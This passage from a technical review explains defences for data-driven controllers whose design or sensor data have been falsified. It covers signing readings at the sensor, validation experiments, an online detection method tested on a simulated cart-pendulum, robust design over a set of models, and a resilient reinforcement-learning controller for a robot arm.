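A provenance record documents where each measurement came from and who has handled it since. Russo mentions encryption as a preventive measure, and Shinohara and colleagues add authentication and physical security. These protect a stored file, but the score-preserving attack changes the readings on their way from the sensor, so a signature added when the file is saved would be applied to data that is already false. The readings must therefore be signed at the sensor, but none of these studies tested such a system.

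A validation experiment checks the finished design against fresh measurements from the real system. If the engineer in the one-variable example sets a deviation of 1 and makes no adjustment, the next reading is 1.5 instead of the expected 0.2, so the design fails the check. The measurements must come through a channel that the attacker cannot reach. The test should begin with small movements and a fallback controller ready, since the design may be unstable.

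Shinohara and colleagues built a controller that does this checking while it runs, and tested it on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. The attacker had falsified the record of the cart's speed but could not alter the records of its position and the pendulum's angle. A standard direct method that used all the data failed in all 20 trials. A controller designed from the two protected records tracked its targets well but sometimes exceeded the speed limit, because it had no trustworthy data about speed.

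The new method starts with that limited controller and adds a small random signal to its commands. It uses the new readings to estimate how speed depends on the commands and the two protected measurements. It then recalculates what the old speed record should have been, which exposes the falsification, and switches to a controller that uses all three measurements. This takes no more than 39 steps of 0.1 seconds, according to the study's formula. The cart briefly exceeded its speed limit at the start and then stayed within every limit.

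The random signal was at most 0.0001, while commands could be as large as 5. A signal this small is informative only because the simulation had no noise, and Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy systems for future work. The method also requires unfalsified readings during operation and protected sensors sufficient to determine the full state.

Robust design makes a controller stable for a whole set of possible models instead of a single estimate. (Training a policy to withstand false observations differs because the design data are not falsified.) The benefit depends on where the set comes from. With $K = 0.2$, the one-variable controller is stable for any $a$ between −0.8 and 1.2, which excludes the true value of 1.5. But if the engineer knows from the physics that $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.6, then $K = 1.2$ is safe regardless of what the record contains. Russo cites 2020 work by Chekan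 and Langbort that widens the set of models to compensate for poisoning while a controller learns online. The studies by Digge and colleagues and of the score-preserving attack did not test their attacks against such a design.

The remaining option is to let the controller keep learning, with a guarantee that it tolerates attacks. *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu and Doan, 2026) proves that its RL controller brings a system close to its target within a fixed time, from any starting point in a given operating region. In a simulation, the controller steadied a two-jointed robot arm while an attacker added false signals to the motor commands for six seconds. The controller always received the true state, so the test provides little evidence about false measurements.

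Vu and Doan's results are more informative about bad initial settings, which poisoned design data would give a controller like theirs. They normally calculate the initial settings from recorded data. When they reversed those settings and multiplied them by 200, the arm still recovered, but it took 57.8 seconds instead of 2.6, and the motors ran close to their limits for long periods.
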